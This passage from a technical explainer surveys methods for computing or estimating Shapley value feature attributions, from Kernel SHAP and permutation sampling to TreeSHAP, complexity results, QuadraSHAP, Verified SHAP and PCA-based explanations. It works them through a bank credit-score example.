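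If she wants to know how a pay rise would change her score, a direct calculation is more useful than any of these averages over coalitions. Under the original formula, her score would rise by 0.4 if her income rose by 1 and her debt rose by 0.8. If her debt stayed the same, her score would rise by 2.

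## Estimating Shapley values by querying the model

The value function determines the Shapley values, but computing them exactly requires evaluating it on all 2ᵈ coalitions of the d features. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, explaining a single decision takes about 17 minutes with 20 features and about 12 days with 30.

One coalition can also take many model queries, because the marginal value function averages the model's output over a sample of real applicants, known as background rows. With 100 rows, each coalition takes 100 queries. At a millisecond per query, computing exact values would take 29 hours for 20 features and more than three years for 30. For some kinds of model, an algorithm can avoid this work by using the model's structure, but someone with only query access has to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

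### Sampling orderings

The most direct estimate, permutation sampling, uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orderings:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Evaluate v with every feature absent.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, evaluate v after each, and credit each feature with the change.
4. Repeat with new random orderings, and average each feature's credits.

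In each ordering, the credits add up to the difference between the output and the reference, so their averages do too, even after very few orderings.

After m orderings, the average of a feature's marginal contributions has a standard error (its typical error) of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of those contributions. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many orderings. If σ is 0.5, a standard error of 0.01 requires (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 orderings. With 30 features and 100 background rows, that is about 7.5 million queries. At a millisecond each, they take about two hours, which is far less than three years but still long for one applicant.

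The interactions determine how much the contributions vary. In the bank's formula with the penalty for combining debt with missed payments, income's contribution is the same in every ordering, so a single ordering gives its exact value. Debt contributes −2 in half the orderings and −5 in the rest, so its σ is 1.5. With few orderings, the applicant could get the wrong main reason for her low score. The true values are −3.5 for debt and −2.5 for missed payments, but after 10 random orderings there is a 17% chance that missed payments appear to have lowered her score more than debt did.

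### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP treats the problem as a regression. It approximates the value function with a formula that has no interactions:

v(S) ≈ v(no features) + the sum of φᵢ over the features in S

It then chooses the φs that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The weight of a coalition, called the Shapley kernel, is

w(S) = (d − 1) / [N(S) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where N(S) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The kernel is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the regression leaves these two out and instead requires the φs to add up to v(all features) − v(no features). Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution, fitted to all the coalitions, is exactly the Shapley values.

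In the bank's case, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3, so we can check the result by hand. Missed payments alone are worth −1. Income and debt together are worth 0, and the total has to be −4, which leaves −4 for missed payments. The best fit for missed payments is the average of −1 and −4, which is −2.5. The same steps give −3.5 for debt and 2 for income.

With more features, the weights differ widely. With 10 features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights, then fits the regression to the sample. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) points out that every sampled coalition helps to estimate all the Shapley values, while a step in an ordering helps to estimate only one.

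Drawing coalitions at random also adds some noise. One coalition may come up three times and another of the same size only once, so the first counts three times as much only by chance. The software described in *shapr* corrects this by recalculating each coalition's weight, given that the coalition came up at least once.

The original Kernel SHAP came with no guidance on how many coalitions to sample. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) propose estimating the standard errors during the run and stopping when the largest is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. For the applicant the gap is 5.5, so the run would stop when the largest standard error fell below 0.055. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions sampled, so we can forecast how many the run will need. If the largest error is 5% of the gap after 1,000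 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 25,000. Covert and Lee inferred this rate from experiments, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) later proved it in *Shapley Values*.

Covert and Lee also built a version of Kernel SHAP that is provably correct on average at any sample size, a guarantee the original lacks. Their version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. The original's bias was negligible in their tests, so the guarantee doesn't justify the extra samples.

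### Pairing each coalition with its complement

A much more effective improvement is to evaluate every sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other features. In tests on four datasets, Covert and Lee found that this pairing reduced the number of samples Kernel SHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, and by 9 on average.

A similar trick in permutation sampling is to follow each ordering with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if features interact only in pairs, a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. The applicant's debt contributes −2 in the order income, debt, missed payments and −5 in the reverse order, for an average of −3.5. With 30 features, the two orderings require 60 coalitions instead of a billion. An analyst can test the assumption of pairwise interactions with a second ordering and its reverse. If they give different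 values, some interactions must involve three or more features.

Which of the two paired methods is better depends on the model. On an artificial value function with 10 features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orderings gave a more precise estimate than a pair of coalitions. But each pair of orderings took about 20 evaluations and each pair of coalitions took two, so Kernel SHAP was more precise for the same number of evaluations. In other researchers' tests on three real datasets, described below, permutation sampling usually needed fewer evaluations than Kernel SHAP.

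Orderings have a clear advantage over paired Kernel SHAP when the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other. Every ordering then gives each group its exact total, which paired Kernel SHAP doesn't guarantee, and only the division within the group is uncertain. For example, the applicant's debt and missed payments add up to −6 in all six orderings.

### OddSHAP

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works so well. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

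v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2

v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

where Sᶜ is the complement of S. Swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged.

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If a feature joins after the features in S in one ordering, it joins after the remaining features in the reverse ordering. For an even function, these two contributions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel. Pairing separates the even and odd parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimate.

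For example, the bank's penalty subtracts 3 when debt and missed payments are both present. The odd part that remains subtracts 1.5 for each, apart from a constant, with no interaction between them. Kernel SHAP's formula fits this perfectly, which is why pairing is exact when features interact only in pairs. Interactions among three or more features can leave an odd part that the formula can't fit.

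OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, adds terms for these larger interactions. With 100 features there are 161,700 possible groups of three alone, so it has to choose among them:

1. It samples coalitions in pairs and evaluates them.
2. It fits a collection of decision trees that predicts a coalition's value from its members, and extracts the strongest odd interactions from the trees.
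3. It repeats the Kernel SHAP regression with those interactions included, and computes the Shapley values of the fitted formula.

By default, it allows one regression term for every ten coalitions. If there are too few coalitions even for the single-feature terms, it returns the trees' Shapley values.

The benchmark covered eight tasks with between 14 and 101 features and 30 predictions per task. The table shows results for four of them, using about 100 coalitions per feature. Each entry is a method's mean squared error divided by OddSHAP's, so a number above 1 means OddSHAP had the lower error. LeverageSHAP is an improved Kernel SHAP that samples all coalition sizes equally often. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the coalition values and then corrects for the trees' errors.

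| Task | Features | Coalitions | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (neural network) | 14 | 1,440 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Cancer (decision trees) | 30 | 2,281 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| Health survey (decision trees) | 79 | 5,864 | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Crime (decision trees) | 101 | 11,126 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With 10,000 coalitions, OddSHAP's squared error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every task and 62 times lower on the cancer data. A typical OddSHAP attribution was therefore about 2.5 to 8 times closer to the true value.

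A fixed design that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the decision-tree tasks, with about a seventh of OddSHAP's squared error on the cancer data. But it did badly on both neural networks, where such interactions are common. OddSHAP is therefore the safer choice when the type of model inside the black box is unknown.

The budgets also understate the number of model queries, because they count coalitions. In the decision-tree tasks, each coalition's value was an average over 50 background rows, so explaining one prediction from the crime data would take about 556,000 queries, which a lender paying per query could hardly afford.

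### Choosing coalitions adaptively

The methods so far fix their sampling plan before evaluating any coalitions. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on the results for earlier ones. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters to that similarity.

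For each candidate coalition, ShaplEIG calculates how much evaluating it is expected to reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together. It evaluates the best candidate, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. If the results suggest that only a few features matter, it can concentrate on coalitions that differ in those features. Kernel SHAP, in contrast, treats all coalitions of the same size alike.

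Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations. The players were features in some tasks and batches of training data or settings of a learning algorithm in others, where each evaluation required retraining a model. ShaplEIG had the lowest error on most tasks at every budget, and on the rest another method beat it only briefly and by a small margin. Rundel and colleagues report error curves but no overall figure for the improvement.

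They also checked whether the gains came from the Gaussian process or from the choice of coalitions. Versions with the same Gaussian process but random coalitions were often much less accurate. Always picking the coalition with the most uncertain value was often worse than picking at random, because evaluating a very uncertain coalition may reveal little about the others. The alternative closest in accuracy to the full method sampled all coalition sizes equally often, as LeverageSHAP does. On the largest tasks, these simpler versions were slightly more accurate for the first 100 steps.

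The drawback of ShaplEIG is the time it spends choosing which coalition to evaluate next. Refitting the Gaussian process takes up to about 2 minutes per step with 16 or fewer players, and up to about 25 minutes with around 100. If evaluating a coalition takes a millisecond, an analyst could evaluate all 65,536 coalitions of 16 features in just over a minute and get exact Shapley values. ShaplEIG therefore makes sense only when each evaluation is slow or expensive, such as when every coalition requires retraining the model.

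### Training a network to output the values

A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day would repeat this work for every applicant. Amortised estimators instead train a neural network, the explainer, to output the Shapley values directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation afterwards takes only one run of the explainer.

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train the explainer on the Kernel SHAP regression itself. They therefore don't need exact Shapley values for many applicants as training examples, which would require the computation that the method is meant to avoid. Each training step draws a random applicant and a random coalition S, and the explainer outputs a value for every feature. The step then compares the sum of the values for the features in the coalition with v(S) − v(no features), and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared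 difference. Given enough data and a large enough network, the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values.

The outputs may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP can divide the discrepancy equally among the features. Suppose the explainer gives the applicant values of 1.8, −3.2 and −2.3. These add up to −3.7 instead of −4, so each value drops by 0.1, giving 1.7, −3.3 and −2.4. The correction always brings the values as a whole closer to the true ones or leaves them unchanged, but a single value can move further from its true value, as the one for income does here.

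*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) describes another option, which is to train the explainer on noisy estimates that take little compute, such as those from a short run of Kernel SHAP. If the noise averages out to zero, an explainer trained on many similar applicants can be more accurate than the estimates themselves.

Jethani and colleagues measured how many evaluations per prediction the sampling methods needed to match FastSHAP on three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000, or 250 to 1,000 with pairing. Permutation sampling needed 300 to 1,000, or 200 to 500 with reversed orderings.

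Whether the training pays off depends on how many explanations the user needs. Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP on two sets of photographs, with each image divided into 196 patches. Dividing the training time by the time saved per image gives the break-even point:

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
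| Explaining 1,000 images with Kernel SHAP | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |
| Break-even point | about 1,530 images | about 135 images |

This compares speed but not accuracy, since nobody can compute the exact Shapley values of 196 patches.

A user who retrains the black box has to retrain the explainer as well. By default, FastSHAP trains two networks in turn, first a surrogate that imitates the black box when some features are missing and then the explainer. To save time, *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) trains one network to do both. It reduced training time by 25% to 61% on eight of ten tabular datasets, but took about 50% longer on the two smallest. In a test on network intrusions where the black box was replaced every day, it reduced the total time by up to 70% compared with FastSHAP.

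LightningSHAP was also usually more accurate than FastSHAP, but both were much less accurate than a long run of a sampling method. On census data, LightningSHAP's distance from the true Shapley values was 0.048, compared with 0.087 for FastSHAP and 0.004 for permutation sampling with 1,000 samples. Napolitano and Cagliero found that the sampling methods became slower overall only after a few tens of thousands of explanations. For a letter explaining why one applicant was refused, sampling seems worth the wait. Amortised estimators are better suited to monitoring a large stream of decisions, where errors in single cases matter less.

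Amortised estimators can need few queries to the black box. They can do this by training a surrogate model to predict the black box's output for a complete training case from only some of its features. The black box then runs only once per training case, and the surrogate handles all the coalitions of features. This could save a lot of money for someone who pays per query, provided that the surrogate imitates the black box well.

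### Errors that more samples cannot remove

Chen (2022), in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, sorts 24 algorithms by how they treat absent features and, separately, by how they estimate the Shapley values. Evaluating more coalitions reduces the sampling error in the estimates, but it doesn't change any error in the value function that comes from the treatment of absent features.

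For the bank's formula that omits debt, the applicant's debt has a Shapley value of 0 under the marginal value function and 0.8 under the conditional one. Running Kernel SHAP longer with the marginal function brings the estimate closer to 0. If the analyst wanted to know what debt indicates about the score, that estimate would be wrong by 0.8 with a very small standard error. The confidence intervals that Covert and Lee propose cover only sampling error, so they would not account for this discrepancy.

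Even with the right definition, the analyst has to estimate the value function from limited data. Under the original formula, the marginal value of the applicant's debt is −2. With 100 background rows, the estimate is −2 × (1 − the average debt in those rows). That average is typically off by 0.1, so the attribution is off by about 0.2. Evaluating all eight coalitions exactly wouldn't help, because they all use the same 100 rows. Running 2,500 orderings to get a standard error of 0.01 makes little sense while this larger error remains.

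One solution is to draw a new background row for each ordering instead of averaging over a fixed set. Single contributions then vary more, but their average has no fixed error, and each coalition takes one query instead of 100. For the applicant's debt, 2,500 orderings would give a standard error of 0.04, and more orderings would reduce it further. Covert and Lee use the same idea for SAGE and Shapley effects, drawing one random case with each coalition instead of averaging over the entire dataset. In their tests, only the versions that combined this with pairing reached the target accuracy within the budget.

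Surrogates cause a similar problem. FastSHAP's default surrogate approximates the conditional value function, and if it predicts badly when income is missing, the explainer learns Shapley values for the wrong function. Training the explainer for longer only brings its estimates closer to those wrong values. Jethani and colleagues show that FastSHAP also works with marginal and baseline value functions, which need no surrogate but require running the black box on cases whose missing features are filled in with other values.

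The two kinds of error are easy to confuse in benchmarks. Napolitano and Cagliero treat the full difference between the neural methods' estimates and the true values as estimation error. But their version of Kernel SHAP fills in absent features from 128 background rows, while the neural methods learn from inputs with those features hidden. Kernel SHAP also supplies the reference values when exact ones are unavailable. Part of the neural methods' apparent inaccuracy may therefore come from a different definition of absence. A benchmark can measure sampling error alone only if all the methods and the reference values use the same value function.

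## When exact Shapley values can be computed

Some models have a structure that lets an algorithm sum over every coalition without listing them, so sampling is unnecessary. The algorithm has to read the model's weights or trees. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call this full access "white-box", as opposed to black-box access, which allows only certain queries. A bank has white-box access to a model it owns, but it usually has to sample if it buys scores from a company that keeps its formula secret.

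"Exact" here means exact for a chosen value function and background data.

### Linear models

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

When a feature joins a coalition, its actual value replaces its average. In a linear model, this changes the output by the feature's weight times the difference between the two values, whichever features are already present, so that change is the feature's Shapley value. For the bank's original formula, three multiplications give the applicant at (1, 1, 1) Shapley values of 2, −2 and −1. Someone who can only query the model, but knows it is linear, can find its weights with d + 1 queries and then compute the Shapley values the same way.

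The formula doesn't require the features to be independent, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. But it doesn't give conditional Shapley values, which also depend on the correlation between income and debt.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and sends each applicant down a branch until she reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The TreeSHAP algorithm from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* computes Shapley values for one tree or for a sum of many. Because Shapley values are additive, it can handle each tree separately and add the results.

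To evaluate a coalition, the original version follows the applicant's own branch when the tree tests a present feature. When the tree tests an absent feature, the method follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to TLd2ᵈ, where T is the number of trees and L the number of leaves per tree.

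TreeSHAP instead handles all the coalitions in one pass through the tree. A leaf's contribution to v(S) is its output times one factor for each feature tested on the way to it. For a present feature, the factor is 1 if the applicant's value leads toward the leaf and 0 if it doesn't. For an absent feature, it is the fraction of training cases that went that way. Features not tested on the path don't affect the leaf's contribution, so the algorithm can ignore them. Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so the algorithm keeps one running total per size instead of one number per coalition. It updates these totals at each test and reuses them for all the leaves below. At each leaf, it removes one feature at a time from the totals to find that feature's contribution.

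According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the running time is at most proportional to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, that is about 2.3 million steps. With the same trees and 30 features, the direct method would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps.

*Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the time for each tree from LD² to LD. Fast TreeSHAP v2 reaches the same speed after some preparation, but it has to store about L2ᴰ numbers per tree, which for a balanced tree is 4,096 at depth 6 and 4 billion at depth 16.

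### Which values TreeSHAP computes

Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of TreeSHAP. The path-dependent version uses the training counts stored in the tree. The interventional version uses a background dataset and computes marginal values.

Suppose a tree deducts 10 points from applicants who have both heavy debt and many missed payments, and nothing from anyone else. For this example, let the two problems be related. Heavy debt affects 40% of applicants, and 25% of those have many missed payments, compared with 5% of the rest. The average output is then −1, so an applicant with both problems has −9 to divide between them:

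| Version | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests debt first | −3.75 | −5.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests missed payments first | −1.30 | −7.70 |
| Marginal | −3.15 | −5.85 |
| Conditional | −1.90 | −7.10 |

The marginal values come from comparing the applicant with each background row. If the row has only one of the two problems, the feature for the other problem gets the full −10. If the row has neither problem, each feature gets −5, and if it has both, each gets 0. Averaging over all the rows gives −3.15 and −5.85.

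The path-dependent values match neither the marginal nor the conditional ones. When the tree tests debt first, the training counts for missed payments come only from people with heavy debt, so they reflect how debt and missed payments are related, but the counts for debt come from everyone and don't. Reversing the order of the tests changes the attributions, although both trees give every applicant the same output. The interventional version avoids this problem and seems the better choice for explaining a decision to an applicant, even though its running time grows with the number of background rows.

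### As hard as computing an average

For other models, there may be no fast way to compute exact Shapley values. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists believe that no such counting method exists.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, in the sense that a fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other.

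One direction follows from efficiency, since anyone who knows the Shapley values and the output can subtract to find the average.

The other direction is easiest to see with yes-or-no features. Suppose we can compute the model's average output for any set of independent probabilities, and let p be the probability that a feature has the applicant's value. We raise p to (p + z)/(1 + z) for every feature except i and compute the average again. This is the same as putting each of those features in the coalition with probability z/(1 + z) and drawing its value at random otherwise. The new average is therefore a weighted sum of the total values of the coalitions of each size, with known weights. Using d different values of z gives d equations, which we can solve for these totals. Doing this once with feature i set to "yes" and once with it set to "no" gives us everything we need to compute φᵢ.

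Average outputs are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, so Shapley values for these models are easy to compute too. For logistic regression, computing either is #P-hard, even though the model only passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. With large weights, that probability is close to 1 when the sum is positive and close to 0 when it is negative. A precise average would then give the number of inputs on each side, which is hard to count. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the result by a reduction from counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. The computation is at least as hard for neural networks with the same S-shaped curve, since a single unit of such a network is a logistic regression.

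These results concern exact answers in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates from sampling, or exact answers for particular models. The output scale also matters. The log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a bank can explain them with the linear formula, but the attributions then add up to a difference in log-odds instead of a difference in probability.

### Dependent features

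Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even for the simplest models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns one of its features unchanged. They assume that this feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. Computing the conditional Shapley values is NP-hard in this case.

Another option is to treat the rows of a dataset as the only possible cases. Computing the average output then takes one pass through the rows, but computing the conditional Shapley values is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP cannot be corrected to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) unless all #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

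*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) classifies combinations of model, value function and data distribution by whether Shapley values are tractable to compute. The most general distributions it covers are hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features. Independent features and finite datasets are special cases.

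| Model | Baseline and marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial time, even with hidden Markov data | Polynomial time if features are independent, hard for finite datasets and hidden Markov data |
| Trees that decide by majority vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

A bank that adds up the outputs of its trees to produce a credit score can explain the score quickly. But if each tree votes to approve or decline a loan and the majority wins, explaining the decision is hard even with a single baseline.

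In their proof, Marzouk and colleagues turn a logical puzzle into a set of trees. The puzzle has m clauses, and a solution must satisfy all of them. They build one tree per clause, which votes yes only if its clause is satisfied and an extra feature is present. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause tree to vote yes. Each coalition of the other features corresponds to one candidate solution. The extra feature therefore has a positive Shapley value exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

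### QuadraSHAP

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes baseline and marginal Shapley values for models that are products of one-feature terms, or weighted sums of such products. The odds in a logistic regression are one such product, because each feature multiplies them by its own factor. Other models of this form include decision trees, some kernel methods and Cox models, which doctors use to compare patients' risk of death or relapse over time.

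Suppose a baseline applicant has odds of repaying of 1. Our applicant's income doubles the odds, while her debt and her missed payments each halve them, so her odds are 0.5. If uⱼ is the factor for feature j, then v(S) is the product of the factors for the features in S, and

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt

If feature j is present with probability t, its expected factor is 1 − t + t uⱼ. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives each coalition its Shapley weight, so one integral replaces the sum over coalitions. The integrand is a polynomial of degree d − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly from its values at ⌈d/2⌉ points.

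For the applicant, two points are enough. Income gets 0.58, while debt and missed payments get −0.54 each, for a total of −0.5. On the log-odds scale, the three values would have the same size, so the choice of scale affects how the features compare.

Fewer points suffice if the user accepts a small error. Before it starts, QuadraSHAP uses the factors to calculate a bound on the error, then picks enough points to guarantee the requested accuracy. In tests on four kinds of model with 1,000 features, a tolerance of one millionth required a median of 4 to 43 points, depending on the model, instead of the 500 needed for an exact answer.

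The largest test used a Cox model with 396,065 features, each measuring chemical marks on the DNA of brain tumour patients. With 30 background patients, an exact explanation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds on a graphics processor. An approximate explanation with a tolerance of one millionth used 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. It differed from the exact explanation by at most 1.75 × 10⁻⁷. The largest difference was the same with a tolerance of 0.1, so it probably came from rounding. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding error or the error from using only 30 background patients.

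This test is easier than it looks from the number of features, because the logarithm of a Cox model's relative risk is linear and the linear formula would explain it almost instantly. QuadraSHAP is useful there only for explaining the risk itself rather than its logarithm. The case for it is stronger for kernel methods, which have no such shortcut. On text classifiers with 5,000 word features, it took 1.5 to 24 seconds per text on an ordinary processor, while an earlier exact method failed to finish any of 100 texts within five minutes.

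### Verified SHAP

Most neural networks are neither linear nor products of one-feature terms. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute a lower and an upper bound for each Shapley value and narrow the gap until the two meet or the user stops the run. The method works on groups of coalitions:

1. Start with all the coalitions in one group.
2. Prove limits on how much the feature can contribute to any coalition in each group.
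3. Multiply the limits by each group's total Shapley weight, and add them up to bound the Shapley value.
4. Split a group in two according to whether some other feature is present, and repeat from step 2.

The bank's formula with the penalty for combining debt and missed payments shows how this saves work. Across all coalitions, the debt of the applicant at (1, 1, 1) contributes between −5 and −2, so its Shapley value lies in that range. Splitting the coalitions by whether missed payments are present gives two groups of equal weight. Debt always contributes −5 in one group and −2 in the other, so the bounds meet at −3.5 without a split on income.

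For a neural network, the limits in step 2 come from bound propagation, which starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates the range of possible outputs of each layer in turn. This requires the network's weights. The ranges are often wider than necessary, but they narrow as the groups get smaller. For networks built from linear pieces, the calculation can finish early, because the bounds are exact once the network is linear across a whole group.

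Boetius and colleagues compared their method with an optimised program that evaluates every coalition. The table shows median times on four of their datasets, with 100 background rows and a ten-minute limit. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Coalitions | Evaluating every coalition | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
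|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | about 10⁶ or fewer | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Largest solved exactly | 2²⁵ | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | out of memory | 49 s | not finished |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | out of memory | 13 s | not finished |

The number of features is a poor predictor of running time. The method failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, yet it took only 34 seconds to compute exact values for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches. That image has 2⁶⁴ coalitions, but the network's output was constant across many of them. Running time also depends on the type of network. On a dataset of mushrooms, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a piecewise-linear network and 670 seconds for one with a smooth activation function.

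For a bank's customers, bounds within 10% of the output may be too wide to determine which of two features mattered more. The method is most clearly useful for testing faster estimators, because it provides the true values for networks where nobody could compute them before. Boetius and colleagues used it to confirm that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than Kernel SHAP on larger problems. They also found that the accuracy of an estimator based on decision trees varied a lot between networks.

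### Models designed to be explained

A developer can also choose a model whose Shapley values take little computation. The values then describe the new model, so they don't explain decisions that an older one has already made.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) proposes ViaSHAP, a neural network that outputs one number per feature and sums them to make its prediction. Numbers that sum to the prediction aren't necessarily Shapley values, so training also penalises the network when the sum for a random coalition of features differs from the change in its own prediction between having no features present and having only that coalition present. FastSHAP uses the same kind of penalty to train a separate explainer.

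The network's values are exact Shapley values only if training finds the best possible solution. Nobody can guarantee that in practice, so the values are estimates, though they were more accurate than FastSHAP's in tests. Increasing the penalty's weight improved the estimates but slowed training, and with an extremely large weight the network failed to learn properly.

Alkhatib and colleagues measured how well ViaSHAP predicts on 25 datasets, using default settings for every method. A version built on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, had the best average rank, but its lead over the tree methods XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Versions built on ordinary neural networks ranked below all other methods, so ViaSHAP restricts which architectures a developer can use without losing accuracy.

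RuleSHAP restricts the model further, which makes its Shapley values exact for the model and its background data. In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression*, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) build each prediction from linear terms and yes-or-no rules, such as whether someone has both heavy debt and many missed payments. The linear terms use the formula for linear models. For each rule, an explicit formula compares the person with every row of the data, as in the tree example above. TreeSHAP gives the same values but takes D + 1 times as long for a single rule with D features.

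RuleSHAP is mainly meant to show how uncertain an attribution is. Its Bayesian regression produces many versions of the model that are plausible given the data, and calculating the Shapley values for each version gives a range for every attribution. Unlike the confidence intervals for Kernel SHAP, this range reflects uncertainty about the model itself.

Spadaccini and colleagues added four features of pure noise to health records from 10,000 people in the Netherlands, then fitted RuleSHAP to the data. None of the noise features got a significant attribution for blood pressure or cholesterol. In the fitted model, the effect of age on cholesterol differed most between the sexes above age 52.

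This caution can make RuleSHAP miss real effects when data are scarce. In simulations with small samples, it missed a feature whose effect was purely curved, because only rules could represent the curve and the data gave too little support for any particular rule. Random forests recovered more of that effect but also attributed effects to pure noise features.

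## Combining principal components with Shapley values

Shapley values are hardest to interpret when features are correlated, and slowest to compute when there are many of them. PCA replaces correlated features with uncorrelated components, and often a few are enough, so it seems to address both problems. The most direct way to combine them is to attribute a model's output to components instead of features. Analysts also use PCA to choose which coalitions to evaluate and to summarise large tables of attributions. Shapley values can also explain why a PCA-based detector flagged a case.

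### Components as the players

If a model takes components as its inputs, attributing its output to them is an ordinary Shapley calculation. Most black boxes take the original features, so the explainer has to convert back and forth. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, describe a value function that works for any recoding of the inputs that can be reversed, at least approximately. With PCA, it takes four steps:

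1. Compute the coordinates of the applicant and of another applicant drawn at random.
2. Keep the first applicant's coordinates for the components in the coalition, and take the rest from the other person.
3. Convert the mixed coordinates back into features and run the model on them.
4. Repeat with other random applicants and average the outputs.

In terms of its components, the bank's original formula is f = 2√2 z₃ − z₂. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), this gives:

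| Component | Her coordinate | Weight in the formula | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, x₃ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |

The marginal values of her features were 2, −2 and −1, so the large effects of income and debt have disappeared. The first component gets 0 for every applicant because the formula ignores it, whereas the third gets 0 only because her income and debt are in balance. The third component would get a large value for someone with a high income and little debt.

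In this example, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same when the players are components, because uncorrelated components of Gaussian data are also independent. The two versions differed when the players were her features, which had conditional values of 0.4, −0.4 and −1.

With other distributions, uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. Suppose the ratio of debt to income is similar among people with small incomes and debts but varies widely among people with large ones. The first and third components can be uncorrelated, but someone with a low first coordinate will almost always have a third coordinate near 0. Step 2 ignores this dependence and might combine a first coordinate of −2 with a third coordinate of 1, which puts debt 2.1 standard deviations below average. If the average debt is $20,000 and the standard deviation is $10,000, that person would have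 an impossible debt of −$1,000. PCA therefore reduces the problem of unrealistic inputs but does not eliminate it.

Using fewer players saves a lot of computation. A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ coalitions, while its first 10 components have 1,024. But the model may rely on the dropped components. The bank's first two components account for 93.3% of the variance in the inputs but only 38.5% of the variance in the score. For someone with an income of 1 and average values otherwise, both components get a Shapley value of 0, even though her score is 2. The values add up to the score of the features rebuilt from these components, which is 0, so the analyst has to compare that score with the real one to notice the problem. The analyst can guard against this by treating all the dropped components together as one extra player, which would get the whole 2 in this example.

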